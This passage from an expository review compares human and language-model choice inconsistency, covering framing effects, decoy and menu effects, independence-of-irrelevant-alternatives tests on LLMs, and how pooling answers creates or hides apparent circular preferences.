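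Ties can make up most of the data. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of pairs received identical scores. When the model directly compared tied pairs for which a reference standard favoured one answer, it picked a winner 98% of the time. Almost all of these pairs would count as conflicts under the *TrustJudge* definition, though none is a preference reversal. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared a Llama model's scores with existing labels of which answer was preferred. The preferred answer scored higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so the scores contradicted the label in about 7%.

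A fair comparison with people should therefore use the same response formats, report ties separately, and report reversals in each direction. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, includes prompts that ask a model for the most it would pay for a gamble and prompts that ask it to choose between two gambles. The closest human figures are those for buying prices, where reversals are split much more evenly between the two directions than they are for selling prices.

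A model tested on whether its choices match its prices should be compared with people who took the same kind of test, not with people who were asked to repeat a choice. Grether and Plott's students, playing for real stakes, chose one gamble while pricing the other higher in 35% of decisions. Spicer's participants switched on 19% of repeated choices between gambles. A model that contradicted its own prices in 25% of its choices would look more consistent than people against Grether and Plott's figure, but less consistent against Spicer's.

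## Answers that change with the wording

Changing only the wording of a question can change people's choices, but in a single person this framing effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary inconsistency. Most psychologists avoid that problem by giving each wording to a different group and comparing the groups. This comparison shows whether wording matters, but not how many people it affects.

### The disease problem

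The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students in the United States and Canada to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. They described the outcomes to one group as lives saved and to another as deaths.

| | Lives-saved wording (152 people) | Deaths wording (155 people) |
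|---|---|---|
| Sure programme | 200 people will be saved: chosen by 72% | 400 people will die: chosen by 22% |
| Risky programme | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are: chosen by 28% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: chosen by 78% |

Under either wording, the sure programme saves 200 people and 400 die, while the risky one saves 200 on average. But support for the sure programme was 50 percentage points lower when the wording mentioned deaths.

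Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for slightly less than the one before. A later version of the theory values *x* lives at about *x* to the power 0.88. Saving 200 people is then worth 106 units, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only 93, so the sure programme looks better. With deaths, 400 for certain counts as 195 units of harm and a two-thirds chance of 600 as 186, so the gamble looks better. (This ignores the theory's adjustments to the probabilities. Its extra weight on losses multiplies both harms equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison.)

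Later studies have found the same effect, but usually at about half the size. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues gave the problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples as part of the Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). The shift was statistically significant in the expected direction in 31 samples and in the opposite direction in none. Its overall size was *d* = 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original study.

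Cohen's *d* is the gap between two groups in standard deviations, which is hard to picture when people are choosing between two options. It can be converted into a correlation:

*r* = *d*/√(*d*² + 4) = 0.60/√4.36 ≈ 0.29

If the groups are equal in size and the choices split about evenly overall, *r* also equals the difference between the groups' percentages. An effect of 0.60 therefore means that about 64% choose the sure programme under one wording and 36% under the other, a shift of 29 points.

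Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, brings together several other estimates, which are close to that one.

| Evidence on risky choices | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's original groups | 50 |
| Many Labs, 36 samples | about 29 |
| Meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems (1999) | 22 |
| Survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries (2022) | about 30 |
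| Experiment varying the stakes, probabilities and subject matter (2022) | about 26 |

The survey reported a standardised effect, so the 30 points again assume an even split.

The size of the effect also depends on the kind of study. In a 2018 meta-analysis that Kühberger co-wrote, average effects ranged from 0.16 to 0.91.

Moral judgments shift by a similar amount. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on how positive and negative wording affects them. The average effect size was 0.50 when each person saw only one wording, though there were signs of publication bias.

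### What a group shift proves

Suppose 70% of one group choose the sure programme when they read about lives saved, and 40% of another group choose it when they read about deaths. If the groups are large and randomly assigned, each shows roughly how the other would have answered. At least 30% of people would then answer the two wordings differently, because the share choosing the sure programme cannot fall by 30 points unless at least 30% of people switch.

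The true share could be much higher, because people whose answers change in opposite directions cancel each other out. All three of these populations of 100 people would produce the same 70% and 40%.

| | Sure under both | Sure only for lives saved | Sure only for deaths | Risky under both | Answer differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30% |
| Unrelated answers | 28 | 42 | 12 | 18 | 54% |
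| Most changes | 10 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 90% |

If a share *p* of people choose an option under one wording and a share *q* choose it under the other, the share who would change their answer is at least the gap between *p* and *q* and at most the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*. For Tversky and Kahneman's students, the range is 50% to 94%, before allowing for sampling error. Equal shares alone would not prove that anyone was consistent.

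No participant in the original experiment saw both wordings, so the group percentages don show how many individuals would change their choice with the wording. Kühberger rounds the results to 75% choosing the sure programme for lives saved and 75% choosing the risky one for deaths, and writes that these participants showed the effect while the other 25% did not. With those percentages, the share who would follow the predicted pattern across both wordings could be anywhere from 50% to 75%.

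### Asking the same person both ways

Researchers can find individual rates only by giving both wordings to the same people. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, did this with 292 Princeton undergraduates. The students saw the two versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between and different names for the programmes.

In all, 28% of the students chose different programmes under the two wordings. Three-quarters of those changed in the predicted direction, so about 21% of all students showed the framing effect and 7% changed in the opposite direction. LeBoeuf and Shafir report that Keith Stanovich and Richard West found similar proportions in 1998.

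The same students also voted twice in an imaginary election. The candidates' policies stayed the same, but the candidate who represented the status quo differed between versions, so more than the description changed. This time 38% of students switched, but only 57% of the switches were in the predicted direction. About 22% of students switched as predicted and 16% switched the opposite way, which looks much more like ordinary inconsistency with a slight bias in the predicted direction.

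In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) report a lower rate for a slightly altered disease problem. Participants read the two wordings one after the other, and about 20% showed a framing effect. The researchers excluded the 47% who failed a fairly hard comprehension question, so the rest may have been more careful than most people.

*True and Pseudo Framing Effects* (Frisch, 1989) reports a much higher rate, with 65% of 31 students answering the two versions of the disease problem differently. But they answered on a scale from 1 to 10, and any change of number counted as a different answer. In the moral dilemma study, 49% of ratings on a seven-point scale changed even though the dilemmas were the same, so Frisch's 65% is not comparable with rates for choices between two options.

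### Taking out ordinary switching

Some of the 28% in LeBoeuf and Shafir's study would have changed their answer even if the wording had stayed the same. The researchers did not repeat either wording, so the ordinary switching rate for this problem is unknown. If it were 20%, close to the rate in Spicer's first experiment with gambles, rewording would add only eight percentage points.

However, the share of people whose preference depends on the wording is larger than 8%, because random errors also hide some framing effects. Someone who prefers the sure programme under one wording and the risky one under the other will still give matching answers if they make a single mistake. With the same error rate throughout, these people give different answers 80% of the time, and people with a fixed preference do so 20% of the time. If *f* is the share whose preference depends on the wording, then

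0.8*f* + 0.2(1 − *f*) = 0.28

and *f* is about 13%. The result depends heavily on the assumed switching rate. At 10%, the rate Hey found, *f* would be about 23%.

We can also use the direction of the changes to check how much is noise, without a rate borrowed from elsewhere. If people have fixed preferences and are equally likely to err under both wordings, their errors should produce as many changes in one direction as in the other. Since 7% of students changed against the prediction, about 7% would have changed in line with it by accident, which leaves 14% whose changes noise does not explain.

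But LeBoeuf and Shafir's data also suggest that both calculations understate the influence of wording. In their first answers, 25% of students chose the risky programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 57% when they were described as deaths, a difference of 32 points. If students had treated the second version as a new question, the changes in individuals' answers should have produced about the same net shift, but it was 14 points.

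The likely reason is that some students recognised the problem and stuck to their earlier answer. Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard were just as susceptible to the wording the first time, but 79% of them were consistent across the two versions, compared with 65% of the others. Careful thought seems to have helped them avoid contradicting themselves, but it didn't seem to reduce the influence of the first wording. In another study, Irwin Levin and colleagues presented the two versions a week apart and found that people who enjoyed thinking were no more consistent than anyone else.

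The first answers give a rough estimate of how many people would answer differently if they met each wording afresh. The 32-point shift means that at least 32% would. A switching rate of 20% corresponds to an error rate of about 11%, which shrinks the shift to about 77% of its error-free size. Correcting for this, about 41% of people would have preferences that follow the wording, assuming nobody's preferences run the opposite way. With noise included, about 45% would answer differently.

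People asked both versions within an hour contradict themselves about 28% of the time, but would do so perhaps 45% of the time if they could not remember the first version. A language model that receives each wording in a separate conversation has no earlier answer to remember, so the higher figure is the fairer comparison.

### Do the two wordings say the same thing?

Counting these changes as inconsistency assumes that the two descriptions give people the same information. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie challenged that assumption in 2006 with the information-leakage objection. They argued that a listener can still learn something from a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent statements.

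McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a measuring cup filled to the halfway line. People are more likely to call it half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that someone has poured water out. In another experiment, Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a research team's record to a manager, and people were more likely to mention the number of successful projects if the team was strong and the number of failures if it was weak. A manager who gives more money to a team with "30 successes out of 50" than to one with "20 failures out of 50" may therefore be responding to real information in the wording.

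The same could be true of Nora. If her friend tends to mention rain only when a place is unusually wet, "wet on three days in ten" is a hint that other destinations are drier, and choosing the city is sensible.

This objection works best when the wording describes a single quality of a single thing. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown that it applies to the disease problem, where the wording presents both programmes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths. The objection would explain the usual result only if a speaker's decision to talk about lives saved revealed something that favours the sure programme over the risky one, and it isn't clear what that would be.

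David Mandel made a different objection, which does apply to the disease problem. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The sure programme would then be better than stated under the first wording and worse under the second, so people who changed their choice would be responding to different facts.

If that were the whole explanation, adding the word "exactly" should remove the effect. Simmons and Nelson tried this in *Exactly* (2013) and the effect remained. They also report results from a colleague who runs the "exactly" version with his students each year. Across two years and 250 students, 63% chose to save exactly 200 people, but only 25% chose to let exactly 400 die. Walch also found an effect with the German equivalent of "exactly". With "at most", the effect reversed, as one would expect if people pay attention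 to explicit limits. McKenzie and colleagues add that similar effects occur with gambles for money, where few people would read a stated prize as a minimum.

The descriptions also differ in what they leave out. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, whereas the risky programme's description covers both possible results. Kühberger found in 1995 that the effect disappeared when he stated both halves of the sure option, and James Druckman found the same in 2001 with "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". DeKay (2024) compared 81 pairs of fuller and briefer descriptions and found that the size and direction of the effect depended on the pair chosen. But many of the nine pairs that gave matching information under both wordings still produced a significant effect. Missing information accounts for part of the shift in some experiments, but probably not all of it.

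People who have seen both versions of a problem disagree about whether the versions are equivalent. Only 10% of Frisch's students said that the two versions of the disease problem should be treated differently, although 65% had answered them differently. McKenzie and colleagues report that in Frisch's later experiments, between 31% and 53% of those who had shown the effect did not say that the versions should be treated the same. McKenzie's own participants rated giving different answers to the two versions of the disease problem as slightly more reasonable than unreasonable, and arguments for and against consistency barely changed their ratings.

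## Choices that depend on the other options offered

People's preference between two options can also change when the wording stays the same and only the other options on the list differ. This is called menu dependence.

*Attraction to similar options* gives the example of a cinema that sells a small popcorn for $3 and a large one for $6.50. Neither is clearly better, since one is cheaper and the other is bigger. The cinema then adds a medium popcorn for $7. The medium is clearly worse than the large, because it is smaller and costs more, but it is not clearly worse than the small, because it is bigger. Suppose 100 customers buy popcorn before the change and another 100 buy it afterwards.

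| | Small, $3 | Large, $6.50 | Medium, $7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sizes on sale | 50 | 50 | |
| Three sizes on sale | 40 | 58 | 2 |

Hardly anyone buys the medium popcorn, but sales of the large one rise by eight. Researchers call this the attraction effect, with the medium popcorn as the decoy and the large one, which beats it, as the target. If the two groups of customers are alike, at least eight in every 100 would buy the large popcorn only when the decoy is offered.

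Customers might do this if they judge each popcorn by its rank. The decoy pushes the small popcorn from second to third in size, and the large popcorn is no longer the most expensive. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes a model that uses ranks this way, in which a decoy can reverse which of the two original options people choose more often.

### Compromise and similarity

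If the cinema adds a $10 giant tub instead of the medium popcorn, the large popcorn becomes the middle option. A resulting rise in the large popcorn's share is called a compromise effect.

A similarity effect occurs when a new option takes customers mainly from the option it resembles. If the cinema offers the small popcorn in a second flavour at the same price, the 50 people who used to buy the small one might split evenly between the flavours. The large popcorn, which used to sell as well as the original small one, now outsells it two to one, although nobody has changed their mind about size. Each customer could be following their own fixed ranking, so a similarity effect in a group is not evidence that anyone in it is inconsistent.

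A random utility model, in which people draw a ranking at random and choose the highest-ranked option available, can produce the similarity effect but not the attraction effect. Under any given ranking, a person offered a new option either switches to it or makes the same choice as before, so no existing option's share can rise. This condition is known as regularity.

Whether random utility can account for the compromise effect depends on how the effect is defined. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) defines it as a rise in the middle option's own share, which random utility rules out. Random utility does allow the large popcorn's share to rise relative to the small one's without itself increasing. That would happen if most people who bought the giant tub would otherwise have bought the small popcorn.

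A stricter condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same regardless of what other options are available. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* explains that the similarity effect breaks only this condition, while the attraction effect also breaks regularity. Changed odds are therefore weaker evidence of inconsistency than a rise in an option's share when another option is added.

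### How often people follow a decoy

Regularity held up in the data longer than the other conditions. In 1982, Huber, Payne and Puto showed that adding a decoy could raise the share of an existing option. According to *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, researchers have since found this attraction effect in choices between gambles, choices between consumer products, and even simple perceptual judgments.

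Most of those experiments concerned money or shopping. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, asked 51 students to choose between rescue plans after a hurricane. Plan A had a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and plan B had a 30% chance of saving 33. A third plan served as a decoy, clearly worse than one of these two. In the first version, the decoy had a 40% chance of saving 22 people, which made it worse than A. In the second, it had a 25% chance of saving 33, which made it worse than B. A student who chose A in the first version and B in the second had both times chosen the plan that was clearly better than the decoy.

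Each student answered ten such pairs of questions, mixed together. Another 150 students chose between gambles with the same numbers, repeating an experiment Wedell published in 1991. Both versions of each question offered three options, so the number of options could not explain any difference in choices.

In the paper, students followed the decoy both times in 15% to 20% of pairs for gambles and 10% to 20% for rescue plans. Someone who picked A or B by coin flip would do so 25% of the time. As with framing, the direction of the reversals is more informative than their total, so the table shows the share of all reversals that followed the decoy. In the rest, the student went against the decoy, choosing B when it was worse than A and A when it was worse than B.

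| Type of decoy | Wedell's gambles | Hao and Lewis's gambles | Rescue plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than the target in one respect | 75% | 66% | 84% |
| Worse than the target in both respects | 74% | 57% | 76% |
| Worse than both A and B (control) | 45% | 45% | 33% |

With the first type of decoy, reversals in the direction the decoy favored outnumbered those in the opposite direction by about two to one for gambles and five to one for rescue plans. If the reversals in the opposite direction are all noise, and noise produces just as many in the favored direction, the decoy accounts for reversals in very roughly 8% to 10% of pairs of gambles and 8% to 16% of pairs of rescue plans. With the control decoys, Hao and Lewis found no reliable difference between the two directions.

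In the gamble experiment, students who more often reversed their choices to follow the decoys also chose gambles with higher average payouts. This fits theories that menu dependence makes good use of noisy information, but carelessness could also explain the correlation. The decoys had lower average payouts than the other gambles, and a pair in which a student chose a decoy could not count as a reversal, so careless students who picked decoys would have had both fewer reversals and lower payouts.

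Hao and Lewis then used dilemmas that involved more than numbers, such as which prisoner to release given the age of the victim and the motive for the crime. These also produced attraction effects, but their size varied between scenarios, partly because people ranked the motives differently. A decoy that most people consider clearly worse than the target may not seem worse to someone who takes a different view of robbery to pay for a pet's treatment.

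### Pictures, tastes and wine

The attraction effect is much harder to find when the options are more realistic. Frederick, Lee and Baskin reported in 2014 that it often failed to appear when people saw pictures or tasted drinks instead of reading numbers. Yang and Lynn also had difficulty finding it, and Trendl, Stewart and Mullett reported in 2021 that they had failed to find it with realistic options. A decoy can only sway people who notice that the target is better than it. This is easy to notice when one plan saves 25 people and another saves 22 with the same probability, but harder with two photographs of hotel rooms.

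Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the effect in 3.6 million wine purchases from a British supermarket chain. They picked 20 pairs of popular wines in which one wine was cheaper and the other had better ratings from users of a wine app. Shops stocked different wines at different times, so the researchers could compare how each pair sold alongside different alternatives. When one wine in a pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines, preference shifted towards it by roughly 1%.

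That figure doesn't measure the effect of one clear decoy, because the researchers compared a wine with the average of its rivals, which probably blurs the effect. They also had to infer what was on the shelves from what other customers bought in the same shop that day, and nobody assigned wines to shops at random. Still, the gap between 1% and the laboratory figures suggests that a human rate measured from choices between numbers would be a poor guide to how people shop.

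People don't always show the compromise effect, even in experiments that use numbers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, asked 501 people to choose between printers, televisions and phone plans from written descriptions of price and quality. Adding a decoy made people more likely to choose the target, but making an option the middle one of three had no detectable effect overall. The compromise effect appeared only among people who took longer to answer.

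### Slime moulds and honeybees

*Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making* lists reports of attraction effects in many other species. Latty and Beekman reported one in slime moulds, Shafir and colleagues in honeybees, and other researchers in starlings, hummingbirds and dogs. In related experiments, the extra option was visible but unavailable. Cats changed their preference between foods when one alternative was out of reach, and empty feeders affected which feeders honeybees chose. The empty-feeder result is not clearly an inconsistency, because an empty feeder may give bees useful information about similar feeders.

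Slime moulds, which have no nervous system, show menu dependence, and so do university students. We therefore learn very little about how capable a language model is from finding that its choices are menu-dependent.

The animal reports don't show whether more capable species are menu-dependent less often. Finding out would require rates from comparable tests, but each species chose between different things. A list of species in which someone found an effect also doesn't show how often researchers looked for one and found nothing.

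### Decoys for language models

Early tests found that decoys affect language models much as they affect people. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found the attraction effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in choices between job candidates, and the size of the bias varied much more in GPT-4, the more capable model. Liu and He (2024) found that decoys affected ratings of how credible information was in more conditions and topics for models than for people. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer's *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (2025) reported attraction, compromise and similarity effects in several GPT models, as well as a repulsion effect, in which a decoy helps the competitor instead of the target. The appropriate human comparison for all these attraction tests is a laboratory experiment with written options, such as Hao and Lewis's. Comparing them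 with the wine figure would make the models look unusually suggestible.

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) used a language model to guide simulated travellers' choices between roads. Adding a third road that almost nobody took raised the share of travellers on one of the other roads from 69% to 74% in one case and from 55% to 66% in another. Both increases violate regularity. Like the popcorn sales, they are changes in group shares, so they are not comparable to the share of individuals who reverse a choice. The paper presents the experiment as a proof of concept.

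Peng and colleagues made the most direct comparison with people. They gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and asked it to make the same purchases as that person. These "digital twins" showed no attraction effect, although the people did, possibly because the twins chose the target much more often than people to begin with, which left less room for a decoy to increase that share.

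The twins also chose the target less often when adding a more extreme option made the target the middle one. Peng and colleagues call this a negative compromise effect, but it isn't necessarily inconsistent. The extreme option was a strong competitor, and in a random utility model, adding one can reduce how often any of the other options is chosen.

### When a useless option changes the odds

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested 12 models for independence of irrelevant alternatives. Each model chose between two investments, described by their expected return and how much that return varied, and replied with a single letter. The researchers then added a third investment with a lower return and more risk than either of the others, so this was not a test of the attraction effect.

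If *r* is the factor by which the odds between the original two investments changed, in whichever direction, the score is

2/(1 + *r*)

A model whose odds stay the same scores 1. A score of 0.5 means that the odds changed by a factor of three, which would turn an even split into 75% to 25%. The models' average scores ran from 0.122 for Gemma 4, a factor of about 15, to 0.920 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a factor of about 1.2. GPT-4o scored 0.301, although its choices in the same study never violated transitivity by forming a circle.

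These scores partly measure how decisive a model is. One extra percentage point of expected return changes Gemma's odds far more than Llama's, so the same disturbance lowers Gemma's score more. Buchanan and Foster's estimates of that sensitivity allow a rough correction. The change in Gemma's odds is equivalent to the effect of about 1.8 extra points of return, compared with about four for Llama. By that measure, Gemma was the steadiest of the seven models with published weights, although it had the lowest score.

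Large changes in odds may also have no visible effect. A model that picks one investment 99.9% of the time will still pick it more than 98% of the time after its odds fall by a factor of 15. This fits Buchanan and Foster's finding that the models' rankings were fairly stable and that the instability mattered mainly when two investments were close. They tested only quick answers and leave open whether the effect persists when a model reasons first.

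The closest human evidence is the control condition in Hao and Lewis's experiments, where the third option was also worse than both others and reversals showed no tendency in either direction. But Hao and Lewis counted changed choices and compared one set of three options with another, so their result can't be converted into a score on Buchanan and Foster's scale. That would require asking people the same question, with and without the useless option, often enough to estimate their odds of choosing each option.

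### When changed odds are an advantage

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a similar test on Jev, a commercial model that sorts text into categories, such as the kind of help a bank's customer wants. When both the right category and its strongest rival had a real chance, adding one more category typically changed the odds between the two by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, after allowing for random variation between identical requests.

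As in the similarity effect, a new category that resembled the wrong answer took probability from that answer. When the researchers added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the right answer's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%. If the odds had stayed fixed, it would have dropped to about 49%, because the wrong answer was now on the list twice.

Fixed odds would have hurt accuracy here. Rajput and colleagues also tested Kev-4B, a model that scores each category separately and so keeps its odds almost constant. On a set of hard cases, its accuracy fell from 75% with two categories to 58% with 255, most of them irrelevant, while Jev's fell from 73% to 63%. But long lists of irrelevant categories also pushed Jev's odds towards the wrong answer, so its menu dependence was only partly useful.

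Jev's results are best compared with human judgments of similarity, because both involve matching things rather than wanting them. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) found that people's odds of choosing one option over another in such judgments also depend on the other options offered. This dependence was as prominent in randomly generated questions as in questions designed to provoke it, and differences between people did not explain it.

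## One person, many people, and one model sampled many times

Suppose Nora and two friends, Omar and Priya, are planning a holiday together and vote on two destinations at a time.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | coast | mountains | city |
| Omar | mountains | city | coast |
| Priya | city | coast | mountains |

These are the three rankings from Nora's urn, now each held by a different person. The group chooses in a circle, each time by two votes to one: coast over mountains, mountains over city, and city over coast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits this voting paradox to Nicolas de Condorcet, who presented it in 1785.

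A researcher who saw only the vote totals might conclude that these people have circular preferences, although none of them does. This is an aggregation artefact, a pattern that appears in pooled data but not in any of the people, question sets or samples that were pooled. Experimenters often pool answers because each participant gives only a few. Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021), in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences*, warn that larger samples and replications cannot detect or repair such artefacts. If 3,000 voters were split equally among the three friends' rankings, every majority would still be two to one, and repeating the vote would produce the same circle each time.

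Davis-Stober and others argued that violations of weak stochastic transitivity in one perceptual experiment came from averaging over different types of trial. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, who ran the experiment, called that analysis misleading and stood by their findings in *Reply to Davis-Stober et al* (2016).

### Eleven answers instead of one

Pooling can also hide inconsistency. Someone with a fixed ranking and an 11.3% error rate chooses in a circle about 10% of the time if she answers each question once. Now suppose she answers each question 11 times and the researcher records only the majority answer. That answer is wrong only if she makes at least six errors:

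P(majority wrong) = Σ C(11, *k*) *e*ᵏ(1 − *e*)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 6 to 11

C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* answers out of 11. When *e* is 11.3%, the sum is about 0.06%. The rate of circles also falls to about 0.06%, or one triad in 1,700, although she is as erratic as before.

Condorcet proved a more general version of this, the jury theorem. If jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more reliable than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. Here the 11 answers are the jurors. If she remembered her first answer and repeated it ten times, the answers would not be independent, and the rate of circles would stay at 10%.

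Taking the majority strengthens whatever tendency the chooser already has, so for some choosers it produces more circles.

| Chooser | Circles in single answers | Circles in majorities of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking, 11.3% error rate | 10% | 0.06% |
| Flips a coin for every answer | 25% | 25% |
| Draws one of the three friends' rankings for every answer | 33% | 68% |
| Circular preference, 11.3% error rate | 70% | 99.8% |

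If a researcher compares a model's majority answers with people's single answers, a model that makes random errors around a fixed ranking will look far more consistent than people who do the same. A fair comparison uses the same number of answers per question for both.

### A person or a crowd?

Researchers usually collect many answers from a language model by sending it the same question repeatedly. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each answer. Some studies treat 100 such answers as if they came from 100 people.

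Brousse and Radpour (2026) argue against this in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*. They asked 108 people to rate someone's ability from 1 to 5 after reading a sentence like "Even Mike can bake a cake" or "Only Mike can bake a cake". They also asked Llama 3.3 70B each question 20 times. People's ratings for the "only" sentences averaged 4.31 and varied a lot, while the model gave a 5 every time. On a subset of the sentences, the model's answers stayed highly stable when the researchers doubled the temperature, because randomness has little effect when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer.

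Some other models vary more. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) compared the first words that 100 people thought of when they saw a cue word with 100 answers from each of three models. For "beach", people gave 30 different words, and 47% said "sand". Mistral, a small model, gave 17 different words and said "sand" 49% of the time. Qwen, the largest of the three, said "sand" all 100 times. The paper compares Qwen to a single "prototypical" participant.

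A model's answers may not vary in the same way as people's. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) found that models' ratings varied less than people's overall, and that the items on which people disagreed most were a poor guide to where a model's ratings varied. The paper suggests that prompting a model repeatedly is more like asking the same person several times than asking many people.

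Sampling one model many times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than like questioning many people, but the model's answers are more independent than a person's. Each answer normally comes from a fresh conversation, so the model cannot remember its earlier answers. It also cannot keep to one ranking for a while and then switch to another, as some of Birnbaum and Bahra's students seem to have done. Its answers are therefore independent, as the majority calculation requires, while a person's are only roughly so. Experimenters cannot reproduce this condition in a person, who would have to forget each question immediately after answering it.

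Many different models might be a better stand-in for a crowd. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how abstract or how moral each word was, five times each. Agreement among the models about a word accounted for about 32% of the variation in ratings. Individual models' stable reactions to particular words accounted for another 17%, apart from any general tendency to rate high or low. A model's own unusual ratings on the other scales were the best predictor of its unusual ratings on a given scale, so in this respect each model behaved like a distinct individual.

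A group of models would still be less varied than a group of people. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared models' answers with those of people from different cultures on how they would expect to express emotions. On average, the models' answers correlated at 0.72 with one another but only 0.47 with people's.

### Sixty sets of moral choices

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues show how much pooling can change the conclusions about a single model. They used short descriptions of people breaking one of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The model had to choose which of two violations was morally worse. In one pair, a boy throws rocks at cows (physical care) and a former general says publicly that he would never buy an American product (loyalty).

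Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six groups of descriptions, from the most serious to the least, and showed every pair in both orders, so there were 12 sets of 21 choices for each model. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to "1" and to "2" as the first piece of text in its reply, rather than sampling answers, so the models could not reason before answering.

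They tested each set against the three models that *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* had applied to people: the weak utility model, a strict version of it, and the random utility model, which allows any mixture of rankings. Here the strict version requires a language model to choose the higher-ranked option at least 90% of the time, rather than at least half the time.

| Language model | Weak utility: sets passed | Strict version: sets passed | Random utility: sets passed | Weak and random utility, after pooling |
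|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | passed both |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | passed both |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | passed both |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | passed both |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | failed both |
| All | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 of 60 (13%) | 13 of 60 (22%) | 4 of 5 passed both |

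A chooser who flipped a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking only 0.24% of the time, far below the model's 60% pass rate. In 15 of the 24 sets that failed the weak test, only one of the 35 triads was circular. Across all 60 sets, the violations that the paper lists add up to 39 circular triads out of 2,100, or 1.9%. This rate is based on the answer the model was more likely to give for each pair, so it is comparable with rates for people's usual choices over many repeats, not with rates for single answers.

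The random utility test can be harder to pass than the weak one when a model is nearly certain of its choices. Suppose a model picks A over B 99.9% of the time and B over C 99.9% of the time. To pass, it must pick A over C at least 99.8% of the time, the minimum that any mixture of rankings allows. If it does so only 99% of the time, it fails, even though a single ranking matches almost all of its choices.

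In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the model's ranking or which triads violated transitivity. With one group of descriptions, it nearly reversed Grok's ranking, and physical care went from the worst violation to the second least bad.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, as many studies of AI morality do. Four of the five models now passed both the weak and the random utility tests, but none passed the strict one. All four ranked physical care as the worst violation and loyalty as the least bad. Gemini passed the random utility test on the pooled data despite failing it in all 12 of its sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artefact and write that the pooled rankings matched none of the separate ones. In their detailed results, however, GPT-5.2's pooled ranking matches its ranking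 for the fourth group of descriptions, in both orders.

Averaging can make choices fit the random utility model even if they didn't fit before. Choices that already fit will still fit after averaging, because the random utility model allows any mixture of rankings, and averaging such mixtures gives another one. In an extreme case, an AI model that always picks whichever description comes first will pick each principle exactly half the time when averaged over both orders, so it passes the random utility test without comparing the principles.

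Under the weak utility model, averaging can remove circular choices or create them. In the paper's example, one set of choices fits the ranking A, B, C, and another fits the ranking B, C, A.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Second set | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 55% |

The average runs in a circle, although neither set does.

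Pooling still has uses. Averaging over both orders is the standard way to cancel out a preference for the first or second position, and a pooled ranking can fairly summarize a model's overall tendencies. But it doesn't show that the model followed that ranking in any particular set. The ranking may also reflect the descriptions as much as the principles, since people had rated the physical care violations as more serious than the loyalty violations in all six groups.

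### Why people passed and models failed

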